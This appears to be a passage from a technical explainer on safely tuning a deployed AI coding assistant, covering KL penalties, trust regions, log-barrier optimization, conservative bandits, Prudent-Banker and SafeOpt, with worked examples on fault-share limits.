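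The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy $\pi_0$. This limit still allows large changes. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so an output that the reference policy produced once in a million responses could appear in about 2% of them.

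If rewards have no upper limit, the penalty can fail completely. An output with probability $q$ under the reference becomes common once its reward exceeds the others by about $\beta \log(1/q)$. For a one-in-a-million output with $\beta = 1$, that is about 14. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, the largest error to expect among such rare outputs grows more slowly than $\log(1/q)$, so the penalty exceeds it once $q is small enough. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, the largest error grows faster than $\log(1/q)$, and some badly mis-scored outputs will overcome the penalty at any $\beta$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore concludes that the penalty doesn't mitigate such errors. The assistant's scores of 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, but a reward model's predictions might.

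The reference may also be too permissive. For a language model, it is usually a model trained to predict what people write. A predictor that is uncertain about what a trusted person would do has to give some probability to things that person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit relative to such a predictor is not reliable for controlling an advanced agent. Their proof concerns agents more capable than the models of 2024, but they also fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the problem could arise in practice.

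Operators can detect cumulative drift by measuring each version's KL divergence from a fixed, fully tested version. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so ten equal updates in the same direction produce about 100 times the divergence of one. An operator who compares each version only with the previous one would miss this growth.

### Small averages and rare behaviour

Even a strict limit on the average divergence allows large changes in rare behaviour. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. At 10,000 sessions a day, an output that used to appear about once in 100 days would appear about 100 times a day.

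Averaging divergence over requests also hides changes. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a rare programming language. For those requests, the new model always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in 1,000 times, and the two models are identical on all other requests. The divergence is 6.9 for the rare language but only 0.0007 on average. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no limit on the average divergence can bound the largest divergence in a single context.

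That largest divergence is what matters for a *trust region*, the set of new versions close enough to the old one that data from the old version can predict how well they will do. If the predicted gain is larger than the largest possible prediction error, the new version is certain to be better. For a response of $T$ tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the error is $T(T-1)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest divergence at any token. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and 4,096 tokens, the bound is 1,677, which is too large to be useful when no reward exceeds 1.

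Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, but in the same example these are between 4 and 8, depending on what else the developer knows about the divergence, so they still guarantee nothing. For a short output, such as a code suggestion of 50 tokens, the classical bound is about 0.25 and one of the new ones is about 0.05. Even the smaller bound is too large, because it is five times the gain of 0.01 that the assistant's operator is hoping for.

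Clipping each token's probability ratio does not enforce a trust region, because the rest of the response still contributes to the update. Li and colleagues instead discard a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds the limit. However, their check covers only the contexts in the sample, and a type of request that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would be missing from the assistant's logs on about 90% of days.

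### A safe distance for the threshold

Limits on weights and outputs restrict faults only indirectly. The operator can also derive a safe distance from the 2% fault limit itself. Let $L$ be the most that the fault share can change per unit of threshold, and let $\hat c$ be an upper confidence bound on the current fault share. Moving the threshold by $r$ raises the share by at most $Lr$, so every setting within

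$$r = \frac{\tau - \hat c}{L}$$

of the current one respects the limit $\tau$. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization*, use this rule to keep perturbed trial points safe. For the new central setting, they allow only half the distance.

Once all the fault reports for one day's sessions are in, the assistant's estimated fault share is 1.2%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. The worst case is 1.4%, which is 0.6 points below the 2% limit. If the share changes by at most 10 points per unit of threshold, the largest safe move is $0.6/10 = 0.06$. The operator can therefore run trials at 0.25 and 0.35, each 0.05 from the current threshold of 0.30. The fault share at 0.25 would be at most 1.9%.

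The central threshold can't move far on this evidence. If it moved to 0.28, the lower trial would be at 0.23, outside the safe distance from 0.30. Before making that move, the operator would have to measure the fault share at the new setting or make the perturbations smaller.

### If the rate of change is wrong

Suppose the fault share actually changes by 20 percentage points per unit of threshold. At a threshold of 0.25 it is 2.2%, and the 5,000 sessions served there produce about 110 faults instead of the permitted 100. Any rate above 16 points per unit would break the limit. The confidence bound does not protect against this, because it describes only the fault share at 0.30.

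The operator would be slow to notice. When those sessions are 24 hours old, programmers have reported only 63% of the faults, so the apparent share is 1.4%, which looks acceptable. Even the complete count varies by about ten through chance alone.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* that underestimating such constants can make a supposedly safe set unsafe, while greatly overestimating them slows progress. They suggest increasing the constants after a violation, but on a live system, users would already have received the faulty code by then.

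The assistant's logs can provide a more cautious figure. Suppose that 5% of sessions have a held-back suggestion scored between 0.25 and 0.30, spread evenly over that range. If the scores are accurate, programmers would accept at most 30% of these suggestions. Even if every accepted suggestion were faulty, the fault share would rise by at most 1.5 percentage points over a distance of 0.05, or 30 points per unit. At that rate, the largest safe move is 0.02.

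Trials at 0.28 and 0.32 would be safe at this rate, but the operator would need about six times as much traffic to estimate the slope equally well. The 10-point figure is based on the assumption that at most a third of the additional accepted suggestions are faulty. A third seems high, since only 1.6% of sessions with an acceptance now have a fault, but programmers have not yet seen any suggestions scored below 0.30.

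### The log-barrier method

Ordinary gradient steps would take the threshold right up to the fault limit, where the safe distance shrinks to zero and tuning stops. A *log barrier* adds a term to the objective that makes settings near the limit unattractive. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most complete version of the method, called LB-SGD. For an objective $f$ and one limit on a cost $c$, the operator maximises

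$$B(x) = f(x) + \kappa \log\big(\tau - c(x)\big) ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive weight. With several limits, each adds its own logarithm. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The gradient is

$$\nabla B(x) = \nabla f(x) - \kappa\,\frac{\nabla c(x)}{\tau - c(x)} ,$$

so the push away from the limit gets stronger as the margin $\tau - c$ shrinks.

Suppose the assistant's fault share actually rises by 10 points per unit as the threshold falls, both curves are straight, and $\kappa = 0.004$. At 0.30 the margin is 0.008 and the slope of $B$ is $-0.2 + 0.004 \times 0.1/0.008 = -0.15$, so the operator lowers the threshold. At 0.24 the margin is 0.002 and the two terms cancel, so the threshold settles there with a fault share of 1.8%. The fault limit would allow 0.22, where the kept share is 0.4 percentage points higher than at 0.24. A smaller $\kappa$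 would bring the threshold closer to 0.22 but leave less room for error.

The operator can't see any of these quantities exactly. Each update of LB-SGD therefore goes as follows:

1. Measure the objective and the cost $n$ times at the current setting, and once at each of $n$ random points a distance $h$ away.
2. Estimate both gradients from the differences with the two-point estimator, averaged over the $n$ points.
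3. Put these estimates and the average measured margin into the formula for $\nabla B$ to get a direction $g$.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound $m$ on the margin, and an upper bound $\theta$ on the slope of the cost in the direction of $g$.
5. Move by $\eta g$, with the step size
$$\eta = \min\left\{ \frac{m}{2\theta + \sqrt{mM}}\cdot\frac{1}{\|g\|},\ \ \frac{1}{\hat M} \right\} .$$

Here $M$ is a known upper bound on how fast the slopes can change, and $\hat M = M + 10\kappa M/m + 8\kappa\theta^2/m^2$ bounds the curvature of $B$ near the current setting. Both terms in the step size shrink near the limit. For the assistant, with $M = 1$ and an exactly known margin, $1/\hat M$ falls from 0.09 at a threshold of 0.30 to 0.01 at 0.24.

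The trial points must be safe too. Usmanova and colleagues draw directions of fixed length, because a normal distribution would occasionally put a trial far outside the safe region. They also limit $h$ the same way they limit the step, so $h$ shrinks with the margin.

### Why every setting stays within the limit

A move of length $r$ raises the cost by at most $\theta r + Mr^2/2$. The first term in the step size keeps $r$ small enough that this bound is at most $m/2$. So if the current setting is within the limit, the next one is too. Since the starting setting is known to be safe, every later setting is within the limit by induction.

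A limit can be violated only if a confidence bound fails. If each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of any violation over $T$ updates with $k$ limits is at most about $kT\delta$, so each bound must be stricter than it would be for a single check. Keeping the total risk to 5% over a year of daily updates requires a $\delta$ of about 0.00014, which increases the uncertainty in one day's fault share from 0.2 to 0.4 points. The assistant's largest safe move would then shrink to 0.04, so the operator could not run the trial at 0.25 without pooling about two days of fault reports.

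Usmanova and colleagues prove that the margin stays above a fixed fraction of $\kappa$, because close to the limit the barrier's push outweighs everything else. Tuning therefore doesn't stall, as it soon would if every update halved the margin. The proof assumes that near the boundary some direction always leads away from all the nearby limits at once. For the assistant, raising the threshold does this. If one limit required a higher threshold and another a lower one, there might be no such direction. The guaranteed fraction also shrinks exponentially with the number of limits, from at most 1/24 with one limit to about 1/44,000 with three.

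### The extra measurements

Dividing by a small margin magnifies the noise. At a threshold of 0.30, a day's fault share has a standard error of 0.11 points, which is 14% of the 0.8-point margin. At 0.24, the standard error is 0.13 points and the margin is only 0.2 points, so the operator would need 24 days of traffic to reduce the standard error to 14% of the margin.

Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted value requires $\kappa$ and the final margin to both be about as small as $\varepsilon$. An error of $e$ in the margin then changes the barrier's gradient by about $e/\varepsilon$. Keeping this change below $\varepsilon$ requires $e \le \varepsilon^2$, and averaging noise down to $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ measurements per update.

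For a convex problem with $d$ parameters, LB-SGD needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^6$ measurements in total, compared with $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ for a method that is given the permitted region in advance. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 64 instead of 8. At an accuracy of one percentage point, the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^3$ is a million, and the assistant has only 3.65 million sessions a year.

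The method can still be practical when measurements are easy to collect. Usmanova and colleagues used it on simulated robots with a policy of about 588,000 parameters, starting from a policy that was safe on an easier task. When the task became harder, the robots stayed within their safety limit but performed slightly worse than robots trained with a standard alternative, which exceeded the limit. Some of the theory's assumptions didn't hold because the gradients came from a learned model of the environment.

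### Newer safe methods

Safe tuning can go faster if larger updates are allowed in safer directions. The simple distance rule treats every direction as equally risky. Guo and colleagues estimate the slope of each limit and add an allowance for curvature, so their rule permits long moves away from the boundary. In their example, the current setting is 1.49 and the limit is at 1.5. The simple rule permits settings between 1.4836 and 1.4964, while theirs permits 1.1502 to 1.4998. But their guarantee assumes exact measurements, and the estimated slope may be wrong when measurements are noisy.

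Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, avoid dividing by the margin. They charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and maximise $f - \lambda c$. A high enough price gives a safe solution, and they lower it in steps small enough that each solution is within a safe distance of the last. If the operator can measure noisy gradients directly, the total number of measurements grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

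| Shape of the problem | LB-SGD | Usmanova and Levy, one limit |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, with curvature above a fixed minimum | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Convex | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Not convex | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |

The method must solve a series of complete optimization problems, one for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. Usmanova and Levy acknowledge that this makes it harder to use online. Handling several constraints increases its complexity by another factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

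Chen and colleagues apply the log barrier to human feedback. In their method, ZO-LBPG, judges decide which of two responses is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether a single response is acceptable. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from a perturbed copy. Both use the same random numbers, so they differ only where the perturbation changes the choice of a token, which greatly reduces the noise. The method also divides by a lower confidence bound on the margin, which strengthens the push away from the limit when the data is uncertain. With high probability, every updated model and every perturbed copy stays within the limits.

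In the test with eight trainable parameters, none of the models that ZO-LBPG used broke the limit on average harmlessness, while 43.5% of the updated models from a standard method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with ZO-LBPG, compared with 2.94 for the standard method. Because the limit applied to an average, a model that met it could still give harmful answers to some requests.

This test used 256 simulated judges for each question, which comes to about 524,000 judgments per update, or 157 million over the 300 updates. If each of the assistant's sessions supplied one judgment, collecting enough for a single update would take 52 days.

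## Keeping total performance close to a trusted baseline

A log barrier keeps each setting away from a limit on harm, but for a measure such as revenue or the kept share, constraining the total over time is often enough. *Conservative bandits* are methods that choose among several options, such as three thresholds, while keeping the total reward close to what the baseline would have earned.

Wu and colleagues write the requirement as

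$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r(I_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, r_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t ,$$

where $r(I_s)$ is the expected reward of the option chosen in round $s$, $r_0$ is the baseline's expected reward, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the operator can afford to lose. The company that can't fall more than 10% below its current revenue has $\alpha = 0.1$. The limit applies at every moment, so the company can't lose 30% in January and promise to make it up by December.

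### Saving up for a trial

The difference between the two sides is the *budget*. Each round at the baseline adds $\alpha r_0$ to it, and a trial of an option with reward $r$ changes it by $r - (1-\alpha)r_0$. If $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each baseline round adds 0.05. An unknown option might give no reward, so trying it could lower the budget by 0.45, the amount that nine baseline rounds add. In general, a worst-case trial requires $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ baseline rounds, whatever the value of $r_0$.

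The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard method that always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). An option can have a high upper bound because it has done well or because the operator knows little about it, so the standard method explores and earns at the same time. Conservative UCB adds a test before each trial:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on every option's reward.
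2. Pick the option with the highest upper bound as the candidate.
3. Work out the lowest plausible budget after trying the candidate, using the lower bounds for this trial and for all earlier ones.
4. If that figure is zero or more, try the candidate. Otherwise use the baseline.

In the example, the algorithm uses the baseline for nine rounds and tries something new in the tenth. One result is too little evidence to raise the new option's lower bound above zero, so the algorithm counts the trial as a total loss, even if it went well. It then uses the baseline for another nine rounds to rebuild its budget. With four alternatives and a 0.01% chance of error, the simplest confidence bound stays at zero for about the first 140 trials of an option with an average reward of 0.6. After about 3,100 trials, the lower bound passes 0.45, and further trials add to the budget. The higher bound also applies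 to that option's past trials, so the algorithm recovers budget that it had counted as lost.

For the coding assistant, $\alpha = 0.1$ is too high because it would let the operator lose 600 kept sessions a day in pursuit of a gain of 100. With $\alpha = 0.01$, each worst-case trial session must be offset by 99 baseline sessions, which allows 100 trial sessions a day. The operator needs about 9,500 trial sessions before a gain of one percentage point reaches twice its standard error, so the test would take three months.

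Knowing how the threshold works greatly reduces the loss the operator must allow for in each trial session. If only 5% of sessions have a held-back suggestion scored between 0.25 and 0.30, and the other sessions don't change, the kept share at a threshold of 0.25 can't be below 55%. A trial session then uses at most 0.044 of the allowed loss, and each baseline session adds 0.006 to it. The operator can serve about 1,200 trial sessions a day and finish in eight days.

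### What the protection costs

Over $T$ rounds with $K$ alternatives, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha r_0} ,$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically. Ordinary UCB already has the first term, and the second is the price of the limit.

A rough calculation explains its size. Detecting that an option differs from the baseline by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials. If the option is worse, those trials use up about $1/\Delta$ units of the budget, and the algorithm needs about $1/(\Delta\alpha r_0)$ baseline rounds to restore them. If another option is better than the baseline by $\Delta$, each of those rounds adds $\Delta$ to the regret. The $\Delta$s cancel, so each alternative adds about $1/(\alpha r_0)$ to the regret.

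Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that respects the limit has, in some problem, a regret of at least a constant times the larger of $\sqrt{KT}$ and $K/(\alpha r_0)$. The bound holds even if the limit applies only to the final total.

"Conservative Bandits" tested Conservative UCB on a simulated problem with a baseline reward of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. One experiment varied $\alpha$, the fraction of the baseline's reward that the algorithm may lose, over 10,000 rounds. The other fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. Each data point is the average of about 4,000 runs. Tighter limits increased regret, but in long runs Conservative UCB did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Having to learn the baseline's reward made little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that limits only the final total loss, had lower regret but broke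 the running limit in early rounds.

The theoretical regret bound is much higher than the regret in the simulation. For 10,000 rounds, the bound's two terms are about 1,700 and 6,100, ignoring constant factors, while always using the baseline would give a regret of 1,000.

An operator could instead save the whole budget first, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm without further checks. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. If the ordinary algorithm might lose $R$ in total, the operator has to save for $R/(\alpha r_0)$ rounds, or $20R$ in the example. The limit then multiplies the regret instead of adding a term to it. In the simulated problem with $\alpha = 0.1$, $R$ is about 680, ignoring constants, so the saving phase alone would take 13,500 rounds, longer than the experiment.

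### When the best choice depends on the situation

A coding assistant may need different thresholds for different programming languages. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action in each situation by $d$ features and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same in every round, so a result in one situation gives information about others.

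Their algorithm keeps a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. It picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then checks the budget under the least favourable ones. If the budget might fall below zero, the algorithm takes the baseline policy's action instead.

The extra reward lost because of the limit does not grow with the number of rounds. After $m$ trials, the total uncertainty about their rewards is roughly proportional to $\sqrt m$, while the permitted shortfall is proportional to $m$. Once the permitted shortfall exceeds the uncertainty, the algorithm never has to use the baseline again. The fixed loss can still be large, since the bound contains a factor of $d^2/(\alpha r)^2$, where $r$ is the baseline's lowest expected reward in any situation.

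Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. The conservative algorithm never broke the limit, while the ordinary version broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small. All of this depends on the weighted sum being accurate, and the limit applies only to total performance across all situations.

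### Less cautious tests and set dates

Conservative UCB often uses the baseline for longer than the limit requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues showed this in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) by simulating a version that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, so most of conservative UCB's extra regret came from loose estimates of the budget rather than from the limit itself.

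Garcelon and colleagues changed Conservative UCB in two ways. The original algorithm calculates past performance as if every option had been as bad as its lower bound allows, all at once. Theirs adds up the rewards actually received and subtracts a single margin for chance error. Chance errors partly cancel in a total, so with ten options tried equally often, this margin is about a third of the ten separate margins combined. Also, when the favourite option could push total performance below the allowed minimum, their algorithm looks for other options that wouldn't, instead of going straight back to the baseline.

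In 70 simulated problems with ten options each, the two changes together cut regret by more than 51% in every problem. In the problem where they helped least, the new margin alone cut regret by 43% and the wider choice alone by 12%. On a dataset of joke ratings, regret fell by more than half.

Managers may check the total only every week or month. The algorithm can then run a trial whenever returning to the baseline right afterwards would bring the total back within the limit by the next check. With 100 rounds between checks, a baseline reward of 0.5 per round and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first ten rounds can all be trials. In the worst case, they leave the total 4.5 below the limit, and 90 rounds of the baseline make up exactly that amount. The operator learns sooner, and if the checks are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound disappears. This works only if the operator knows the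 dates of the checks or the shortest possible gap between them. If a check can happen at any time, the limit has to hold at every round.

### When rewards keep changing

Past averages predict future rewards poorly if users' habits change or an attacker manipulates the results. Wu and colleagues therefore also consider *adversarial* rewards, which an opponent may choose separately for each round, while the baseline's reward stays fixed and known. Their method adds up only the rewards it has received, and it tries something new only if a reward of zero would still keep it within the budget.

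The extra regret now grows as $1/(\alpha r_0)^2$ instead of $1/(\alpha r_0)$, so the factor in the example rises from 20 to 400. The square arises because an adversarial bandit algorithm can fall behind by about $c\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, for some constant $c$, while the permitted loss is $\alpha r_0 t$. The permitted loss exceeds $c\sqrt t$ only after $(c/\alpha r_0)^2$ rounds. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid the square.

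### Why a fixed baseline can't have near-perfect protection

A percentage limit lets losses grow for as long as the system runs. Even with $\alpha = 0.01$, the assistant could lose 21,900 kept sessions in a year. The operator might prefer a fixed limit on the total loss compared with the baseline, which is called *regret to the baseline*.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that limiting regret relative to a baseline that always picks the same option can greatly increase regret relative to other options. With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, if an algorithm's regret relative to the baseline never exceeds $B$, its regret relative to some other option can reach about $KT/B$. If $B$ is constant, this regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the algorithm may never benefit from a better option.

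Trying an alternative can lose reward relative to the baseline, and the operator has a total budget of $B$ for such losses. If an alternative might be worse than the baseline by $\varepsilon$ per trial, the operator can try it only $B/\varepsilon$ times. But finding out that it is better by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, which is more than the budget allows when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/B$. The operator can therefore miss an improvement of about $1/B$ per round, or $T/B$ over $T$ rounds. When $K$ alternatives share the budget, the total missed improvement can reach about $KT/B$.

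Suppose the assistant's operator insists on losing no more than 100 kept sessions a year. With 3.65 million sessions, $T/B$ is 36,500, which equals the year's gain from moving to a threshold of 0.25. The problem comes from bandit feedback. As Lattimore notes, a learner that sees the results of every option in every round can keep its regret to one option constant with little added regret to the others, because it doesn't have to try the others to learn about them.

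### A baseline that tries every option

The impossibility result doesn't apply if the baseline sometimes picks each option. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) credits this approach to Müller and colleagues, who used it in 2025 for problems where feedback is immediate. The assistant's baseline could serve 0.30 in 90% of sessions, and 0.25 and 0.35 in 5% each. The operator would then get 500 sessions a day at each alternative without departing from the baseline.

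This makes the loss from exploration part of the baseline, so the guarantee doesn't count it. If one alternative had a kept share of only 40%, serving it 5% of the time would lose one percentage point, or 100 sessions a day, for as long as the baseline stayed the same. The guarantee also requires the baseline to include every option, even one that breaks the fault limit, so the operator has to remove unsafe options first.

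### How Prudent-Banker works

Late results make this kind of protection harder, because a trial can look harmless until its losses arrive. Prudent-Banker is designed for adversarial losses between 0 and 1 with arbitrary delays. In each round it follows a learning algorithm with probability $w$ and the baseline with probability $1-w$. The learner, called Banker-OMD, tolerates delay by limiting the total influence of each result on later decisions. The algorithm works as follows:

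1. Calculate $R$, an upper limit on how far the learner should fall behind the best fixed option.
2. Start with $w = 1/R$. Even if the learner does as badly as the limit allows, the expected loss compared with the baseline is $wR = 1$.
3. As results arrive, estimate how much more the baseline would have lost than the best fixed option. Each observed loss counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the option chosen.
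4. If this gap exceeds $2R + \xi$, where $\xi$ is an allowance for unseen losses, double $w$ and restart the learner.
5. If the total delay exceeds the current estimate of it, raise the estimate, recalculate $R$ and start again with a small $w$.

Leaving delay aside, the test in step 4 works because the learner is at most $R$ behind the best option. If the best option is more than $2R$ ahead of the baseline, the learner must be more than $R$ ahead of it, so the mixture has gained at least $wR$ over the baseline. This gain is at least 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, for a total of at least 7. The fourth phase can lose at most 8, so the net loss is at most 1.

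The allowance $\xi$ comes from a worst case for the missing results. If $m$ results are missing, the latest has been pending for at least one round, the one before it for at least two, and so on. The total delay $D$ is therefore at least $m(m+1)/2$, so a total delay of 10 means at most four missing results. Let $q$ be the smallest probability with which the baseline picks any option. While $w$ is at most one half, every option has a probability of at least $q/2$, so a single loss can count for up to $2/q$. Multiplying this by the largest possible $m$ gives

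$$\xi = \frac{\sqrt{8D+1}-1}{q} .$$

With $D = 10$ and $q = 0.05$, the allowance is 160.

### What Prudent-Banker guarantees

Regret against the best fixed option is at most about $\sqrt{T/q} + \sqrt{D/q}$, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues prove that for some delay patterns, no algorithm that protects the baseline this strongly can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. In their detailed proof, however, the allowance contributes a term of order $\sqrt{D}/q$, which is larger than the stated $\sqrt{D/q}$ when $q$ is small.

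In the theorem, the regret to the baseline grows with the logarithm of the total delay, although the abstract describes it as constant. It grows because the algorithm may lose about 1 each time it restarts with a new delay estimate. For a year of the assistant's sessions, each with a delay of 10,000 sessions, these losses add up to about 37 kept sessions.

That is excellent protection, but the assistant would learn almost nothing. With the paper's constants, the first threshold for increasing $w$ would be about 54,000 even if results arrived immediately, and delay raises it further. The best option beats the baseline by only 36,500 sessions over the whole year, so the algorithm would almost certainly stay close to the baseline all year.

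Hu and colleagues tested milder delays than the assistant's. They simulated 100 options over 50,000 rounds, with losses that changed in blocks, and delayed only 3% of the results. The largest total delay was 3,927 rounds, an average of less than 0.1 rounds per decision. They also chose the baseline's main option in hindsight, picking the one that performed best, and gave it a probability of 90.1%.

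Prudent-Banker lost less than a conservative version of a standard adversarial algorithm, but more than Conservative UCB, whose default was that same best option. The weight on Prudent-Banker's learner rose and fell as new delay estimates triggered restarts. The paper is inconsistent about how often Prudent-Banker beat its baseline. According to the appendix, Prudent-Banker mostly did worse with one-round delays, mostly did better with occasional long delays, and did better for a substantial stretch in the case with the most delay. The experiments show the restart rule operating, but they don't show how it would perform with a day-long wait for feedback or a baseline chosen in advance.

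A follow-up, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), replaces the calculated $R$ with a budget that starts small and doubles when the learner's measured regret exceeds it. The algorithm, DUET, doesn't need the run length in advance. It can also choose combinations of items, such as a list of suggestions. In that case, the baseline must sometimes include each item, but it doesn't have to include every possible list. Regret relative to the baseline grows with the logarithm of $T$. The method assumes immediate feedback.

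Both guarantees apply to the average loss over many hypothetical runs, at an end date fixed in advance. An operator has only one run, and its loss could be well above that average. Conservative UCB's guarantee is stronger in this respect because, with high probability, a single run stays within the limit at every moment.

### What a running total permits

A cumulative limit allows a severe failure after a good run. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the assistant's kept share has to average at least 54%. Nine ordinary days at a threshold of 0.30 build up a surplus of 5,400 kept sessions, enough to offset a tenth day on which nobody keeps any code. After 100 days at 61%, the surplus would cover almost 13 such days. Conservative UCB wouldn't choose an option that its data had shown to be that bad, but a large surplus removes the only check on how many sessions it gives to an option with little data.

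The operator can reduce this risk by capping the budget and discarding any surplus. With a cap of 540, the expected total could fall at most 540 sessions short of the 54% standard over any period, the same shortfall as 1,000 sessions with nothing kept. The original limit would still hold, but the operator would have to explore more slowly.

A cap on lost reward doesn't limit harms that the reward doesn't measure. Nine baseline rounds can offset any trial only because the reward can't fall below zero. A suggestion that deletes a customer's database scores zero, the same as one that the programmer ignores.

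## Keeping every trial inside a safe region

A cumulative limit lets good days offset bad ones, and a log barrier evaluates each move using only measurements near the current setting. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which instead models the whole range of settings. The original version predicts a single measure for each setting, with a margin of error, and tries only settings where that measure would stay above a safety threshold even at the low end of the margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended it to model the objective and each harm separately. Tuning the assistant requires this extended version because its kept share and fault share are different measures.

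SafeOpt is a form of *Bayesian optimization*, which uses a probabilistic model to choose each trial. The model can estimate the results of many untried settings from a few trials, so these methods are most useful when trials are slow or expensive.

### Predicting untried settings

The model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurements, it gives the fault share at each threshold $x$ a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$. A *kernel* $k(x, x')$ describes how closely the values at two thresholds move together. A common choice is

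$$k(x,x') = v^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right) ,$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation around $m(x)$, and the *length scale* $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. After one measurement $y_1$ at $x_1$, with noise variance $s^2$, the prediction and its variance become

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+s^2}\,\big(y_1 - m(x_1)\big), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+s^2} .$$

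With more measurements, the same formulas use vectors and a matrix inverse.

Suppose the coding assistant's operator expects the fault share to rise by 0.3 percentage points each time the threshold falls by 0.05, with a standard deviation $v$ of 0.33 points around that guess and a length scale of 0.073. A month of service has shown that the share is 1.2% at a threshold of 0.30. The model predicts a share of 1.5% at 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. At 0.20, which is further from the data, it predicts 1.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

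SafeOpt allows a setting if its upper bound, the predicted fault share plus $\beta$ standard deviations, is within the limit. With $\beta = 2$, the upper bound at a threshold of 0.25 is 1.9%, so the operator may try that threshold. The upper bound at 0.20 is 2.4%, so SafeOpt excludes that threshold, even though its predicted fault share is below 2%.

### Choosing the next trial

With separate models for the objective and the harm, each round of SafeOpt goes as follows:

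1. Fit one Gaussian process to the objective and another to each harm measure, and calculate upper and lower bounds for every setting. A new bound can tighten an old one but never loosen it.
2. Form the *safe set* $S$ of all settings whose upper bound on harm is within the limit. In the first round, this is just the known safe setting or settings.
3. Find the possible *maximisers*, the safe settings that could still be the best. Their upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the highest lower bound in $S$.
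4. Find the possible *expanders*, the safe settings where a good result could admit new settings to $S$.
5. Try whichever maximiser or expander has the widest bounds.
6. Stop when even the widest bounds are narrower than a chosen accuracy, and keep the safe setting with the highest lower bound on the objective.

Suppose the model predicts a kept share of 61% at a threshold of 0.25 and 59% at 0.35, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 points. The upper bound at 0.35 is 59.6%. A month of data shows that the share at 0.30 is above 59.8%, so 0.35 can't be the best threshold. SafeOpt tries 0.25 next because it may be the best and is also at the edge of the safe set. It might do so even if 0.25 looked worse than 0.30, because a low fault share there could let it add lower thresholds to the safe set.

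The operator serves 0.25 to half of the traffic for a week, waits for the fault reports, and measures a share of 1.5%, as predicted. The upper bounds change like this:

| Threshold | Predicted fault share | Upper bound before | Upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.22 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.20 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

SafeOpt now admits 0.22 but still excludes 0.20.

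### What the guarantee assumes

With a probability chosen in advance, every setting that SafeOpt tries is within the limit, and the search ends close to the best setting it can reach from the start through safe steps. This is a guarantee for each trial, not for an average. It depends on four assumptions:

- At least one starting setting really is safe.
- The noise averages zero, and large errors are rare to a known degree.
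- The objective and the harm don't change during the search.
- The true functions fit the kernel, and the operator knows an upper limit on their *norm*.

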